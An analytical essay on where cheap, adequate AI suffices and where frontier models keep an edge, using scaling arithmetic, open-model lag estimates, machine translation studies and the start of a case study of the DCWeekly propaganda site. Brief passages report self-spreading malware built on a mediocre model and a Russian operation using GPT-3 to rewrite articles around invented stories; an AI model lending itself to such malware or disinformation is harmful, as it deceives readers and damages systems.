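# Where adequate AI is enough for influence, and where only the best will do

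## What it means for AI to be good enough

Artificial intelligence (AI) models improve from year to year, and the improvement matters far more in some uses than in others. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and somebody who uses one today would hardly notice a better replacement. A trading program, however, makes money by acting on a price before anyone else does, so a slightly better or faster rival can take most of the profit, even from an excellent program.

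Other uses of AI fall between these two, and where they fall affects who gains influence. *Influence* here means the ability to change what people believe or do, how a market moves, or what a government decides and can carry out. If a ministry, a campaign or a small firm can get the influence it wants from a cheap model that many suppliers sell, the best model in the world gives its owner little advantage over that organization. But if the influence comes from beating somebody else, the owner of the best model can keep its advantage for as long as it keeps the lead.

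### Thresholds, ceilings and opponents

A *capability threshold* is the quality an AI system must reach before it is useful for a given task. Early language models (the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text) could barely produce a coherent sentence, and nobody could build much with them. Somewhat larger models could hold a conversation, and an industry followed. Usefulness usually rises steeply around the threshold rather than all at once, but for a user who needs coherent text the effect is much the same.

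A *practical ceiling* is the quality above which further improvement adds little to the result the user wants. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of a voice-controlled device that has to recognise a fixed list of commands. Recognising rare words better would improve the model but would not help the device's owner. An application can therefore reach its practical ceiling while the technology is still improving. Pilz and colleagues distinguish this from a technical ceiling, where the model has already learned everything its training data can teach about the task. They thought most applications were still far from a technical ceiling.

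Each task has its own ceiling, so one model can be far above the ceiling for one request and far below it for the next. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, asks whether a model needs to solve open problems in mathematics to provide a taco recipe. He also suggests that cost can impose a ceiling. Airliners still resemble the Boeing 747 of the 1960s because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was never worth what supersonic flight cost. The comparison works well for passenger planes but less well for fighter aircraft, which went supersonic in the 1950s at great expense because rivals were doing the same.

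A task is *contested* when the result depends on being better than an opponent, who may also use AI. Pilz and colleagues list trading, lawsuits and the competition for a fixed amount of audience attention, and haggling over a price is another example. They describe content filtering as a task with a ceiling, since a fairly weak language model may already catch most harmful phrases. That seems right until people start rewording their posts to get past the filter. The task then becomes contested, and the filter's owner may want a better model.

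The last term is the *complement*, something besides the model that the task needs, such as data, an audience, legal authority or staff. A government can use a model to sort tax returns because it has the returns. Someone without them can't do this, even with a much better model. When a source of influence is *threshold-limited* (it needs AI of a certain quality and gains little from anything better), a cheap model that is good enough removes one obstacle for everybody. Influence then spreads widely if the complements are common, but otherwise stays with the few people who have them.

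### Cheaper training helps followers and leaders alike

Pilz and colleagues worked out what falling costs do to the distance between rich and poor developers. Their starting point is that the price of training a model to a fixed standard drops quickly. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and about 5 dollars in 2021. Better chips account for part of this and better algorithms for the rest. In their notation, an investment of $i$ dollars buys an amount of computation $f_h(i)$, and algorithms turn this computation (or "compute") into performance $p$:

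$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Both functions rise over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A given sum of money also buys more performance each year, for the leaders as much as for anyone else, which they call the *performance effect*.

They illustrate the two effects with three developers: a giant company, a mid-sized one and an individual. At first none of them can train a model that has some useful ability, X. As costs fall, the giant gets X first, then the mid-sized company, and later the individual. By then the same falling costs have carried the giant well past X, so all three have gained something but their ranking hasn't changed.

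When a task has a practical performance ceiling, the largest developer eventually loses its lead. Past that ceiling, its extra performance gives users nothing more that they want, while the access effect keeps bringing other developers up to the same level. This has already happened with recognizing handwritten digits.

Pilz and colleagues name two situations in which the leaders stay ahead anyway. In zero-sum competition, a marginal lead can still win a disproportionate share of the rewards. A leader may also turn an early advantage in quality into lock-in by building its model into products that people already use, growing large enough to undercut smaller sellers, or shutting them out. Google was then building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, and a customer who has arranged their work around such a bundle may stay with it even when an equally good model is available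 elsewhere. Volume might also keep a leader ahead, since a richer actor can run many more copies of a model that has stopped getting more useful, as Pilz and colleagues note when they discuss defence against misuse.

Their basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone learns of new algorithms at the same time, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. They relax each assumption in turn. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others and increasingly keep their algorithms secret, so the gap should be wider than the basic model implies. But some developers release *open-weight models*, meaning they publish the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run these models without paying to train them.

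### The gap between a fixed budget and a growing one

What if the leaders keep multiplying their spending? Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even this buys only a temporary advantage. They measure quality by *loss*, which says how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). Experiments on language models suggest that the best loss obtainable with an amount of training compute $C$ follows

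$$L(C) = A\,C^{-\alpha} + L_0$$

with $A = 1070$, $\alpha = 0.155$ and $L_0 = 1.7$. The constant $L_0$ is a floor, the part of human text that no model could predict. Everything above the floor shrinks as compute grows, but slowly, because the exponent is small. Ten times the compute removes only about 30% of it.

Now compare a follower who spends 1,000 dollars on every training run with a leader who starts at the same sum and multiplies it each year. Both benefit from better hardware, which yields 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year ($g_h$), and from better algorithms, which make each unit of compute worth 2.8 times as much ($g_{alg}$). The leader's spending also grows 3.57 times a year ($g_i$). With $C_0$ as the starting compute, the gap in loss after $t$ years is

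$$\Delta L(t) = A\left[(g_{alg}\,g_h)^t\,C_0\right]^{-\alpha} - A\left[(g_{alg}\,g_h\,g_i)^t\,C_0\right]^{-\alpha}$$

It starts at zero, rises while the leader pulls away, and falls again once both models press against the same floor. Gundlach and colleagues call the turning point the inflection time, though it is simply the moment when the gap is widest:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\alpha \ln g_i}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\ln g_i}{\ln(g_{alg}\,g_h)}\right)$$

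With their default values the large bracket comes to 1 + 1.27 / 1.37, or about 1.93, and its logarithm is 0.66. Dividing by 0.155 × 1.27 gives about 3.3 years. The table applies their equation to the two developers.

| Years | Leader's budget as a multiple of the follower's | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
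| 3.3 | about 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | about 336,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

After ten years the leader spends roughly 336 million dollars against the follower's 1,000 and has less than half the lead it had at the peak. Most of the paper's inputs hold up fairly well. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks the industry, finds that the compute behind the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost of training them 3.5-fold, very close to the paper's figures. But it estimates much faster progress in algorithms, with the compute needed for the same capability falling about sixfold a year rather than 2.8-fold. Using Epoch AI's rate brings the peak forward to about 2.4 years, while using an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, pushes it back to nine or ten. The lead still rises and then falls with each of these changes, but the timing of the peak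 varies widely.

The larger doubt is whether a small gap in loss means a small gap in usefulness. The table shows the two developers converging if one subtracts their losses, but drifting apart if one divides them. The follower's loss above the floor is about twice the leader's at the peak and about seven times the leader's after ten years. Which comparison matters depends on the task. Gundlach and colleagues support subtraction by fitting loss to scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, where the gap also opens and then closes. Among models on sale, they found that the gap on a harder version of the exam had narrowed a good deal between those costing 0.50 to 1 dollar per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and the best at any price. When they grouped models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay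 constant or even grow, and they call that evidence inconclusive.

Gundlach and colleagues name two large exceptions to their result. One is new training methods. Their argument depends on models all learning to imitate the same body of human text, which gives them a common limit. A model that learns by trial and error, or from data that AI systems generate, does not share that limit, and they say they are unsure whether their result applies to it. The reasoning models that have led the field since late 2024 already rely on trial-and-error training.

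The other exception is contested tasks, where an opponent looks for the situations that its rival handles badly. A difference too small to show up in average performance can therefore decide who wins. In board games, a player whose compute keeps growing exponentially might keep extending its lead over a rival, at least until both approach perfect play.

### Small error rates over many steps

A related problem arises even without an opponent. Exams like MMLU score one answer at a time, but much useful work is a chain of steps, each depending on the ones before. If a job has 100 steps, each goes right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, the job succeeds $0.99^{100}$ of the time, or 37%. At 99.9% per step it succeeds 90% of the time, and at 95% it almost never succeeds.

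Two of these systems would score 99 and 99.9 percent on a test of single steps, but the lower-scoring one fails at most of the jobs its owner gives it. Someone who saw only the scores might reasonably conclude that both systems had reached the ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues model how errors accumulate over a task by raising the single-answer score to the power of the number of steps. They find that the more steps a task has, the longer the big developers keep their advantage.

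This arithmetic understates the chance of success in jobs where somebody can catch mistakes. Suppose a reviewer notices and fixes nine errors out of ten. The rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of success rises from 37% to 90% with the same model. A competent reviewer, or a program that tests each step, can therefore help as much as switching to a model that makes a tenth of the errors. Raffel makes a similar case for putting effort into the tools around a weaker model. One of his examples is self-spreading malware that, by his account, ran on a fairly mediocre model inside a sophisticated framework.

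A model can nearly match a leading one on short tasks and still fall far behind on long ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while Mythos Preview, a leading closed model from the American company Anthropic, scored 99.5%. On a private test that required the models to rewrite whole programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. A comparison on mathematics alone would therefore make it look as if GLM-5.2 had caught up.

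Hacking tests show a similar pattern. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow tasks, but only one from seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. TechInformed describes another simulated attack on a company network, in which the newer open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The later steps are also harder, so compounding probably explains only part of the difference.

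### How fast quality becomes a commodity

*Commodity AI* is AI of a quality that many suppliers offer at low prices or that anyone can run from open weights. A common way to measure how soon AI of a given quality becomes a commodity is to take the best open-weight model and ask how long ago the *frontier models*, the most capable at a given date, were equally good. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, and its *Open-weight models* adds later results for particular skills. CAISI has tested several Chinese models, including GLM-5.2, and found that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives an estimate at the low end of the range.

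| Source | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index, average | 4 (6 on a stricter test) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| Digital Watch on CAISI's test of April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
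| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 |

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ partly because they define the lag differently. Epoch AI's estimate is four months if an open model counts as having caught up once the older closed model is not significantly better, and six months if the open model must score strictly higher. The lag also depends on the date of measurement, since it is shortest on the day a strong open model comes out and grows until the next one. Even when the lag is short, the difference in scores can be large. When GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months before, it scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, while the best closed model scored 60.

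The lower figures may also make the open models look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that these models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public tests, and that leading companies do not always release their best systems. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own private programming test.

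It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's average rose from three months (for January 2023 to October 2025) to four, while AISI's figure for hacking fell from a range of 6 to 10 months in earlier tests. A difference of a few months hardly matters to a user whose task has a practical ceiling, but it may be the whole advantage in a contested task.

Estimates of how fast prices are falling differ even more. Epoch AI measured the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score and found that it fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI cautions that the steepest falls were recent and might not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by researchers at MIT, used a larger collection of prices and found that they fell fivefold to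 tenfold a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years, which is less than a twofold fall per year.

Du's figure need not contradict the others, because he tracks the price of a class of product, and the economy model of 2026 is far better than the economy model of 2023. Someone who wants the same quality as before can periodically switch to a cheaper class, and saves much more than someone who keeps buying in the same class. Du also finds almost no steady decline in the prices of flagship models, which matters for contested tasks. He attributes this to models that reason at length before they answer, which cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that do not. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that such per-use costs will persist. In reply, Epoch AI accepts that they can be significant in the short run but doubts that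 they will last, because the price of any fixed capability falls so fast. Both could be right about different buyers, since a translator can wait a year for the price to drop and a trader cannot.

People can now run some AI of this quality on their own equipment. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 (on a page preserved by Longterm Wiki) that a single gaming graphics card costing under 2,500 dollars could run models equal to the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. In July 2026, Raffel cited many reports that open models on modest home hardware, if set up well, come close to the late-2025 frontier in usefulness for coding. Tunguz, an investor, claims that after 23 months a phone can run a model that matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. His comparison relies on a test of short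 programming exercises, single-step tasks on which a small model is most likely to look as good as a large one.

A benchmark score may also be a poor guide to whether a model is good enough for paying customers. DeepSeek's R1 caused a stir in January 2025 because it scored so close to the leading models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that built Anthropic's business. On Epoch AI's general index, open models were no closer to the frontier in 2026 than before, but they had improved enough in absolute terms to be useful for those jobs.

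## Machine translation, from eBay listings to a translator's own computer

Machine translation is a useful first case because it has been cheap for long enough that economists can measure some of its effects, and because some users stop benefiting from better quality much sooner than others.

### eBay changes its translator

In 2014 the online marketplace eBay had no sites in Latin America, so shoppers there used its US site. The menus appeared in Spanish, but the goods had English titles, so software had to translate each Spanish search into English, find matching goods, and translate their titles into Spanish. eBay used Microsoft's Bing Translator for this until it switched to its own system, for searches in May and for item titles in July.

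The new system was primitive by the standards of 2026. It translated phrase by phrase, using statistics from eBay's own data and from web pages, with a few handwritten rules to keep numbers and brand names unchanged. Language experts also corrected some of its output. To compare it with Bing, eBay asked three linguists to judge translations of the 500 most common searches, and counted a translation as acceptable if at least two said it was right. Bing's translations were acceptable 84.4% of the time and the new system's 91.4%. For the search "ropa femenina", Bing returned "clothes female" and eBay's system "women's clothing". Item titles improved by a similar amount, from 82% acceptable to 90%, according to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*.

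Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, treated the switch as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes conditions for some people and leaves others alone. Sales to Latin America might have risen in 2014 for many reasons, so comparing before with after would prove little. They instead compared the growth of US exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America with the growth of US exports to countries that did not get the new system. If exports to Latin America rose by 25% and exports elsewhere by 10% over the same months, the new system would get credit only for the difference. As an equation:

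$$\log Y_{ct} = \beta\,(T_c \times Post_t) + \gamma R_{ct} + \eta_c + \xi_t + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

$Y_{ct}$ is what US sellers export through eBay to country $c$ in month $t$. $T_c$ is 1 for the Spanish-speaking Latin American countries and 0 for the rest, and $Post_t$ is 1 once the new system is running. $R_{ct}$ is the exchange rate, $\eta_c$ accounts for permanent differences between countries, and $\xi_t$ accounts for anything that affects every country in a given month, such as Christmas shopping. The last term is random error. The number of interest is $\beta$, the extra growth in the countries that got the new translator.

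This comparison works only if exports to the two groups of countries would otherwise have moved together. They had followed parallel paths in the year before the switch, which is some reassurance. But US sellers have limited stock, so selling more coats to Mexico could leave fewer to sell to China. That would reduce sales in the comparison group and inflate the result. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors therefore also compared eBay exports with all US exports, online and offline, to the same Latin American countries. eBay handles only about 1.4% of US exports in the kinds of goods it sells, too little to have much effect on that total.

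| Compared with | Measure | Increase, 6 months either side | Increase, 12 months either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay exports to other countries | Quantity of goods | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| eBay exports to other countries | Dollars | 13.1% | 17.0% |
| All US exports to the same countries | Dollars | 11.8% | 13.3% |

New buyers did not sign up any faster in Latin America than elsewhere, which suggests that heavier advertising there did not produce the pattern. The results were qualitatively similar for eBay's launches of the system in Russia and the European Union, though Russia's annexation of Crimea complicated the Russian case.

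The peer-reviewed version, *Does machine translation affect international trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019), puts the increase at 10.9%, down from the working paper's headline figure of 17.5%. The abstract doesn't explain the drop, which may be partly because the estimate was always sensitive to how it was measured. The 17.5% figure counts goods rather than dollars and uses other eBay countries as the comparison, while 10.9% is just under the lowest figure in the table. The estimated effect of each extra word in an item's title also shrank, from 1.3% to 1.06%. The 10.9% figure is safer to use, and it is still large. Brynjolfsson told MIT News that it was equivalent to making the world 26% smaller, judging by how much distance normally reduces trade in such goods.

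### Which goods and which buyers responded

Translation helped most when buyers had more to read. Sales of goods that differ from one another, such as clothing and antiques, rose by 18.7%, while sales of standardised goods such as phones and books rose by about 6 percentage points less. Someone who wants a particular phone can find it by its model number in any language. Sales also rose more for listings with longer titles.

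Cheap goods gained more than expensive ones. Items under 10 dollars rose by 19.3%, and items over 50 dollars by nearly 6 points less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain this with a small model in which a shopper buys if

$$w - p - s > 0$$

where $w$ is the most the shopper would pay, $p$ is the price and $s$ is the cost, in money, of struggling with the language. Suppose a scarf costs 10 dollars and is worth 12 to the shopper. Two dollars' worth of confusion is enough to lose the sale. With a coat that costs 200 dollars and is worth 240, the shopper will put up with a lot more.

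Experienced buyers, defined as those who had spent at least 2,500 dollars in the previous year, responded about 6 points less than others. The difference was 12 points for goods that vary a lot. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that experienced buyers may already have known more English or used other translation tools.

The inequality also implies a ceiling on the translation quality a shopper needs. Once $s$ is smaller than $w - p$, the shopper buys, and a better translation does not change that purchase. The eBay study gives only indirect evidence about where the ceiling lies. It covers a single upgrade, which raised sales, so Bing's 84.4% was evidently below the ceiling for many shoppers. Among common searches, the new system removed almost half of the bad translations, and a perfect translator could have added only another 8.6 points, slightly more than the 7 that eBay had just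 gained. Translations of rare searches would have had more room to improve, and the study did not measure sales after much better systems arrived.

The study does show that a translation system with a crude method and a modest lead over Bing was already good enough to increase trade. It helped that eBay had the goods, the buyers, a way to pay, and a search box that could use better translations without anybody changing how they shopped. Brynjolfsson warned against generalizing from the result because most uses of AI need many other changes before they produce gains.

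### Translators kept gaining from better models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) found something different among professionals. Merali recruited 300 translators through freelancing websites, a hundred each for Spanish, Hindi and Arabic, to translate short English texts from business, academic and literary sources. Each translated one text unaided, then five more either alone or with one of 13 language models, which varied widely in training compute. Three experienced translators graded the results on a seven-point scale. Participants received a flat fee of $10, plus a $2 bonus for averaging six or more on a text.

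A text took ten minutes on average without AI and just under seven with any of the models. Grades rose only slightly, from 4.51 to 4.71, and that difference could have been chance. Model quality mattered a good deal, though. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time per text by a further 12.3%, raised grades by a quarter of a point (0.18 standard deviations), and increased earnings per minute by 16.1%. The gains did not level off across the 13 models.

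The gains were also very uneven. Merali divided the translators by how fast they had done the unaided text. Ten times the compute cut the time by 21.1% for the slower half, but by only 4.9% for the faster half. The 4.9% comes from an estimated saving of about 21 seconds, with a standard error of about 20 seconds, so it is hard to distinguish from no gain. Some of the faster translators may have been close to a practical limit on speed, at least on ten-minute texts, even though the average across all translators kept improving.

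Smaller models already delivered much of the benefit. Merali used the fitted relation between compute and time to estimate that a model trained with about $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations would give 54.9% of the gain from the largest model in the experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that one trained with about $10^{24}$ would give 72.8%. The largest models had used on the order of $10^{25}$. So a developer needed more than ten times as much compute to get the full gain as to get about three quarters of it. The larger model may well be worth it for a translator, who pays only for using it and works with it all day.

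The eBay results and Merali's can both hold because shoppers and translators use machine translation differently. A shopper wants to know whether the item is a pair of women's boots in the right size, and can tolerate clumsy Spanish. A translator has to deliver a text that a client will accept, so they must find and fix the model's errors. Each error that a better model avoids saves the translator time, until there are none left to correct. In Merali's experiment, the average grade with AI help was still well below the six that earned a bonus.

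Longer texts make the translator's problem worse because errors add up. A system that gets 99% of sentences right will nearly always translate a listing title correctly, but only about 13% of its 200-sentence contracts will be free of errors, and anyone signing a contract has to know where the errors are.

### What the best systems still get wrong

Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has research groups and companies translate the same unseen texts, then asks people to judge the results. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. In most languages, professional annotators marked the errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best overall and came out ahead in 14 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 pairs where they could be compared.

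The human translations at WMT are ordinary commissioned work of varying quality, so the results don't show that machines had overtaken translators. The best systems also still had trouble with slang and misspelling, complicated sentences, specialist vocabulary, and grammatical gender. Spoken material was the hardest, probably because the translators started from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. Literary texts were the easiest because the organisers deliberately picked difficult news, speech and social media posts but had too little fiction to do the same. The English fiction was an amateur story from a fan-writing website.

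Machine translation systems handle specialist terms less well in long documents. Semenov, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task*, gave systems a dictionary of technical terms and checked whether they used it. On single sentences from software manuals, the best systems came close to perfect. On chapters from the annual reports of Hong Kong's monetary authority, up to 2,000 words long and with as many as a thousand dictionary entries, they still fell short. Translating a term three different ways in one report confuses the reader, even if each translation would be fine alone.

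Machine translation is also weaker for small languages. Researchers generally claim near-human quality only for languages with a great deal of written material, and WMT has been adding others to see how well systems handle them. The plan for WMT26 (2026) covers 23 language pairs, including English into Northern Sámi and into Ladin and Ligurian, two minority languages of Italy. It also has a separate track for open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on modest hardware. When the organisers want a human translation for comparison, they now encourage the translator to start from a machine's draft.

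For *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) asked 260 contributors for texts that current systems mistranslate. They accepted a text only if at least eight out of ten systems got it wrong and a reviewer fluent in both languages agreed that a good human translator would get it right. Each text comes with rules for what a correct translation must do. One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". Czech has different words for male and female nurses, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google Translate all chose the female one, although the men's record implies that the nurses are men.

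For a difficult subset of 911 texts, the table shows the share on which each system met every rule. It also shows the rating that bilingual readers gave a sample of the translations before they saw the rules.

| Translator | Met every rule | Readers' rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 99.8% | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9% | 77 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 12.6% | 64 |
| Gemma 4 (open weights) | 9.3% | 58 |
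| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.2% | 53 |
| Google Translate | 1.6% | 39 |

These numbers show that the systems are much further apart than everyday use would suggest. Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, passed 13.6%, about a third as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A person who translates diplomatic notes or jokes has good reason to pay for the best model. The numbers don't measure how often a system fails on a normal text, because contributors chose hard texts. The human contributors were also judged by rules they had written themselves.

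When Zouhar and his co-authors showed a set of language models the rules before they translated, the average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. The models could usually produce the right translation if somebody told them what to watch for. Asking the models to write their own rules first raised the rate only to 12.9%. So in many of these cases the models needed someone to notice the trap in the sentence, which a bilingual person can do and a monolingual user can't.

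Better methods still improve translations. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had language models write several drafts of each passage and then vote on them two at a time. Comparing drafts in pairs gave clearly better results on the previous year's texts than scoring each draft alone, but it requires running the model many more times for each passage, which a translator of contracts might accept and an online shop probably wouldn't.

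### Nine models on one graphics card

Translators often can't use the best systems because clients in defence, finance or patent law may forbid sending documents to an outside company, which rules out DeepL and the big chatbots. In *Translation Analytics for Freelancers II*, Balashov, VanHorn and colleagues (2026) asked whether a freelance translator with these restrictions could manage with a model on their own computer. They ran nine open models on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card that is easy to find second-hand, using free software that can be run with a few typed commands.

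The models translated 1,143 English sentences, a chapter from a guide for people living with paralysis, into four languages. The comparison systems were the best commercial translation service for each language (DeepL, or Baidu for Chinese) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The scores come from COMET, a program that estimates how people would rate a translation by comparing it with a professional one.

| Into | Best commercial service | GPT-5.2 | Best model on the graphics card |
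|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90.07 | 88.75 | 88.91 |
| Russian | 90.72 | 89.91 | 89.55 |
| Japanese | 91.01 | 90.11 | 90.34 |
| Chinese | 91.04 | 89.53 | 89.88 |

The best local model beat GPT-5.2 in three of the four languages and trailed the commercial services by about one point. In Russian, Japanese and Chinese, the best local model was TranslateGemma, which Google built for translation, and in German it was Mistral Small 3.2. An 8-billion-parameter model was among the weakest, but between 20 and 32 billion parameters, size predicted very little about quality. Balashov and his co-authors think the mix of languages in the training data mattered more.

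These are automatic scores on medical text, and there are reasons to be careful with them. At WMT25, a small open model called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for every language pair but one, but human judges ranked it considerably lower. Kocmi and colleagues concluded that automatic scores are biased. COMET also reduces large differences to a few points. On the difficult texts in the *Last Translation Benchmark*, it gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.5 and Google Translate 68.7, although Gemini met the benchmark's rules 26 times as often. Balashov's team is preparing a human evaluation. Its early results suggest that COMET ranks whole systems fairly well but is much less reliable for single sentences, and that some of the professional translations used as the standard were worse than the best machine output.

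The models also translated one sentence at a time, without seeing the rest of the chapter. This probably held back the language models, which can use context, so the scores may understate what a patient user could get from them. According to the study, the best open models produce good first drafts, but anything with serious consequences needs systematic checking. This seems right, given that TranslateGemma met the rules for only 6.5% of the texts in the harder benchmark. A freelancer with a second-hand graphics card has a tool that is adequate for routine text, but still needs to know both languages.

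### Whose advantage shrinks

Knowing a language used to be valuable partly because few others knew it. Cheap translation reduces this scarcity unevenly, and the evidence is better for some groups than for others.

Better models help slow translators far more than fast ones, so speed sets translators apart less. The translators in Merali's experiment earned more per minute as the models improved, but Merali had fixed the fee per text in advance. In an open market, clients who know that the work takes two thirds as long as before are likely to ask for a lower price. Whether translators lose overall depends on how much more translation people buy when it gets cheaper, which neither the eBay study nor Merali's measured. Some of the new demand would not have gone to translators anyway, because a seller would not hire one to translate the listing for a ten-dollar scarf.

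The translator's job also changes. SAP, the German software company, has people correct machine translations of its online help, mainly to keep the terminology right. This work rewards people who notice the one wrong term in a page of fluent text. The models in the *Last Translation Benchmark* lacked a similar skill, which suggests that the safest part of a translator's income depends on judgment and on taking responsibility for the result.

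The best evidence on how machine translation affects people who are paid for knowing English comes from eBay, where experienced buyers responded less to the new system, plausibly because English had already given them access to the goods. The system gave other buyers some of the same access, and the advantage of knowing English shrank a little. The same reasoning should apply to office jobs that use English mostly for reading manuals, emails and product pages, since cheap systems now seem to translate these as well as the work requires. It applies much less to negotiating a contract over dinner, where a good speaker also picks up tone and hesitation and can respond in time. This is an inference from how the tasks work, and the eBay data don't show what happens to wages.

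Machine translation on eBay brought US sellers customers they would not otherwise have reached, without the sellers having to learn Spanish. The quantity of goods sold rose more than their value, so average prices fell slightly, which Brynjolfsson and his co-authors attribute to stiffer competition among US exporters. They conclude that buyers gained more than sellers. The study covered only exports from the United States, so it doesn't show whether a seller in Peru gained as much from reaching American buyers. In principle that seller should gain a lot, because the home market is small. Firms in a large language area also lose some protection, since foreign rivals can now describe their goods in the local language.

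eBay gained on both sides of the trade, because it kept the customers and charged for the sales. In 2014 it also had an edge in translation itself, since it could train on its own listings and Microsoft's general system could not. That edge has probably gone. Zouhar's team spent about 20 cents on average to translate a thousand texts, most of them about a sentence long, so a new marketplace could translate its whole catalogue for very little. It would still have to find buyers, which was the hard part in 2014 as well.

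A large country can employ people who read Russian, Farsi or Korean, but a small one may have only a handful or none. Software now does much of the routine reading, and open models allow a foreign ministry to use it without showing its documents to an American or Chinese company. On Balashov's card, the non-reasoning models took 19 to 40 minutes to translate the 1,143 sentences, so one card could translate about 41,000 to 87,000 sentences a day, more than a small embassy could read. Foreign propagandists can use the same models to write fluently in the small country's language.

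The large state keeps its lead where the systems are weakest, which is in recorded speech (including intercepted calls), dialects, small languages, and texts where one ambiguous word matters. It also has people who can tell when a translation is wrong. A small state that relies on the software alone will usually understand a foreign newspaper, but it will sometimes be confidently mistaken about a diplomatic note and have no one on staff who could notice.

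## Websites filled with AI-written propaganda

Propagandists need less accuracy from a language model than diplomats or translators do. Readers of a fake news site have no original to compare an article with, and a garbled paragraph does the operator little harm, so a less capable model should be enough. Researchers could check this on a real campaign after a Russian operation switched to a language model in 2023.

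### DCWeekly stops copying and starts rewriting

DCWeekly.org looked like a small American news site. Its journalists did not exist, and nearly all its articles came from other outlets. Those articles served as cover for about a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One was that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it. The BBC and Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023.

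The Clemson researchers had copied its archive before the exposure. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Every article published before 20 September was copied word for word from a text published elsewhere, except that "DC Weekly" sometimes replaced the original outlet's name. From then on the wording was new, but each article's facts, quotations and pictures still matched a story that another outlet had run the same day. One article from 20 September carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

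GPT-3 dates from 2020, and its successor GPT-4 had been out for six months. The notice doesn't establish the exact version, since models often misreport what they are, and the operators may have used GPT-3.5. Either way, they had not used the best model available. Researchers at Georgetown University had tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 for disinformation by 2021, according to Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of 'Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021).

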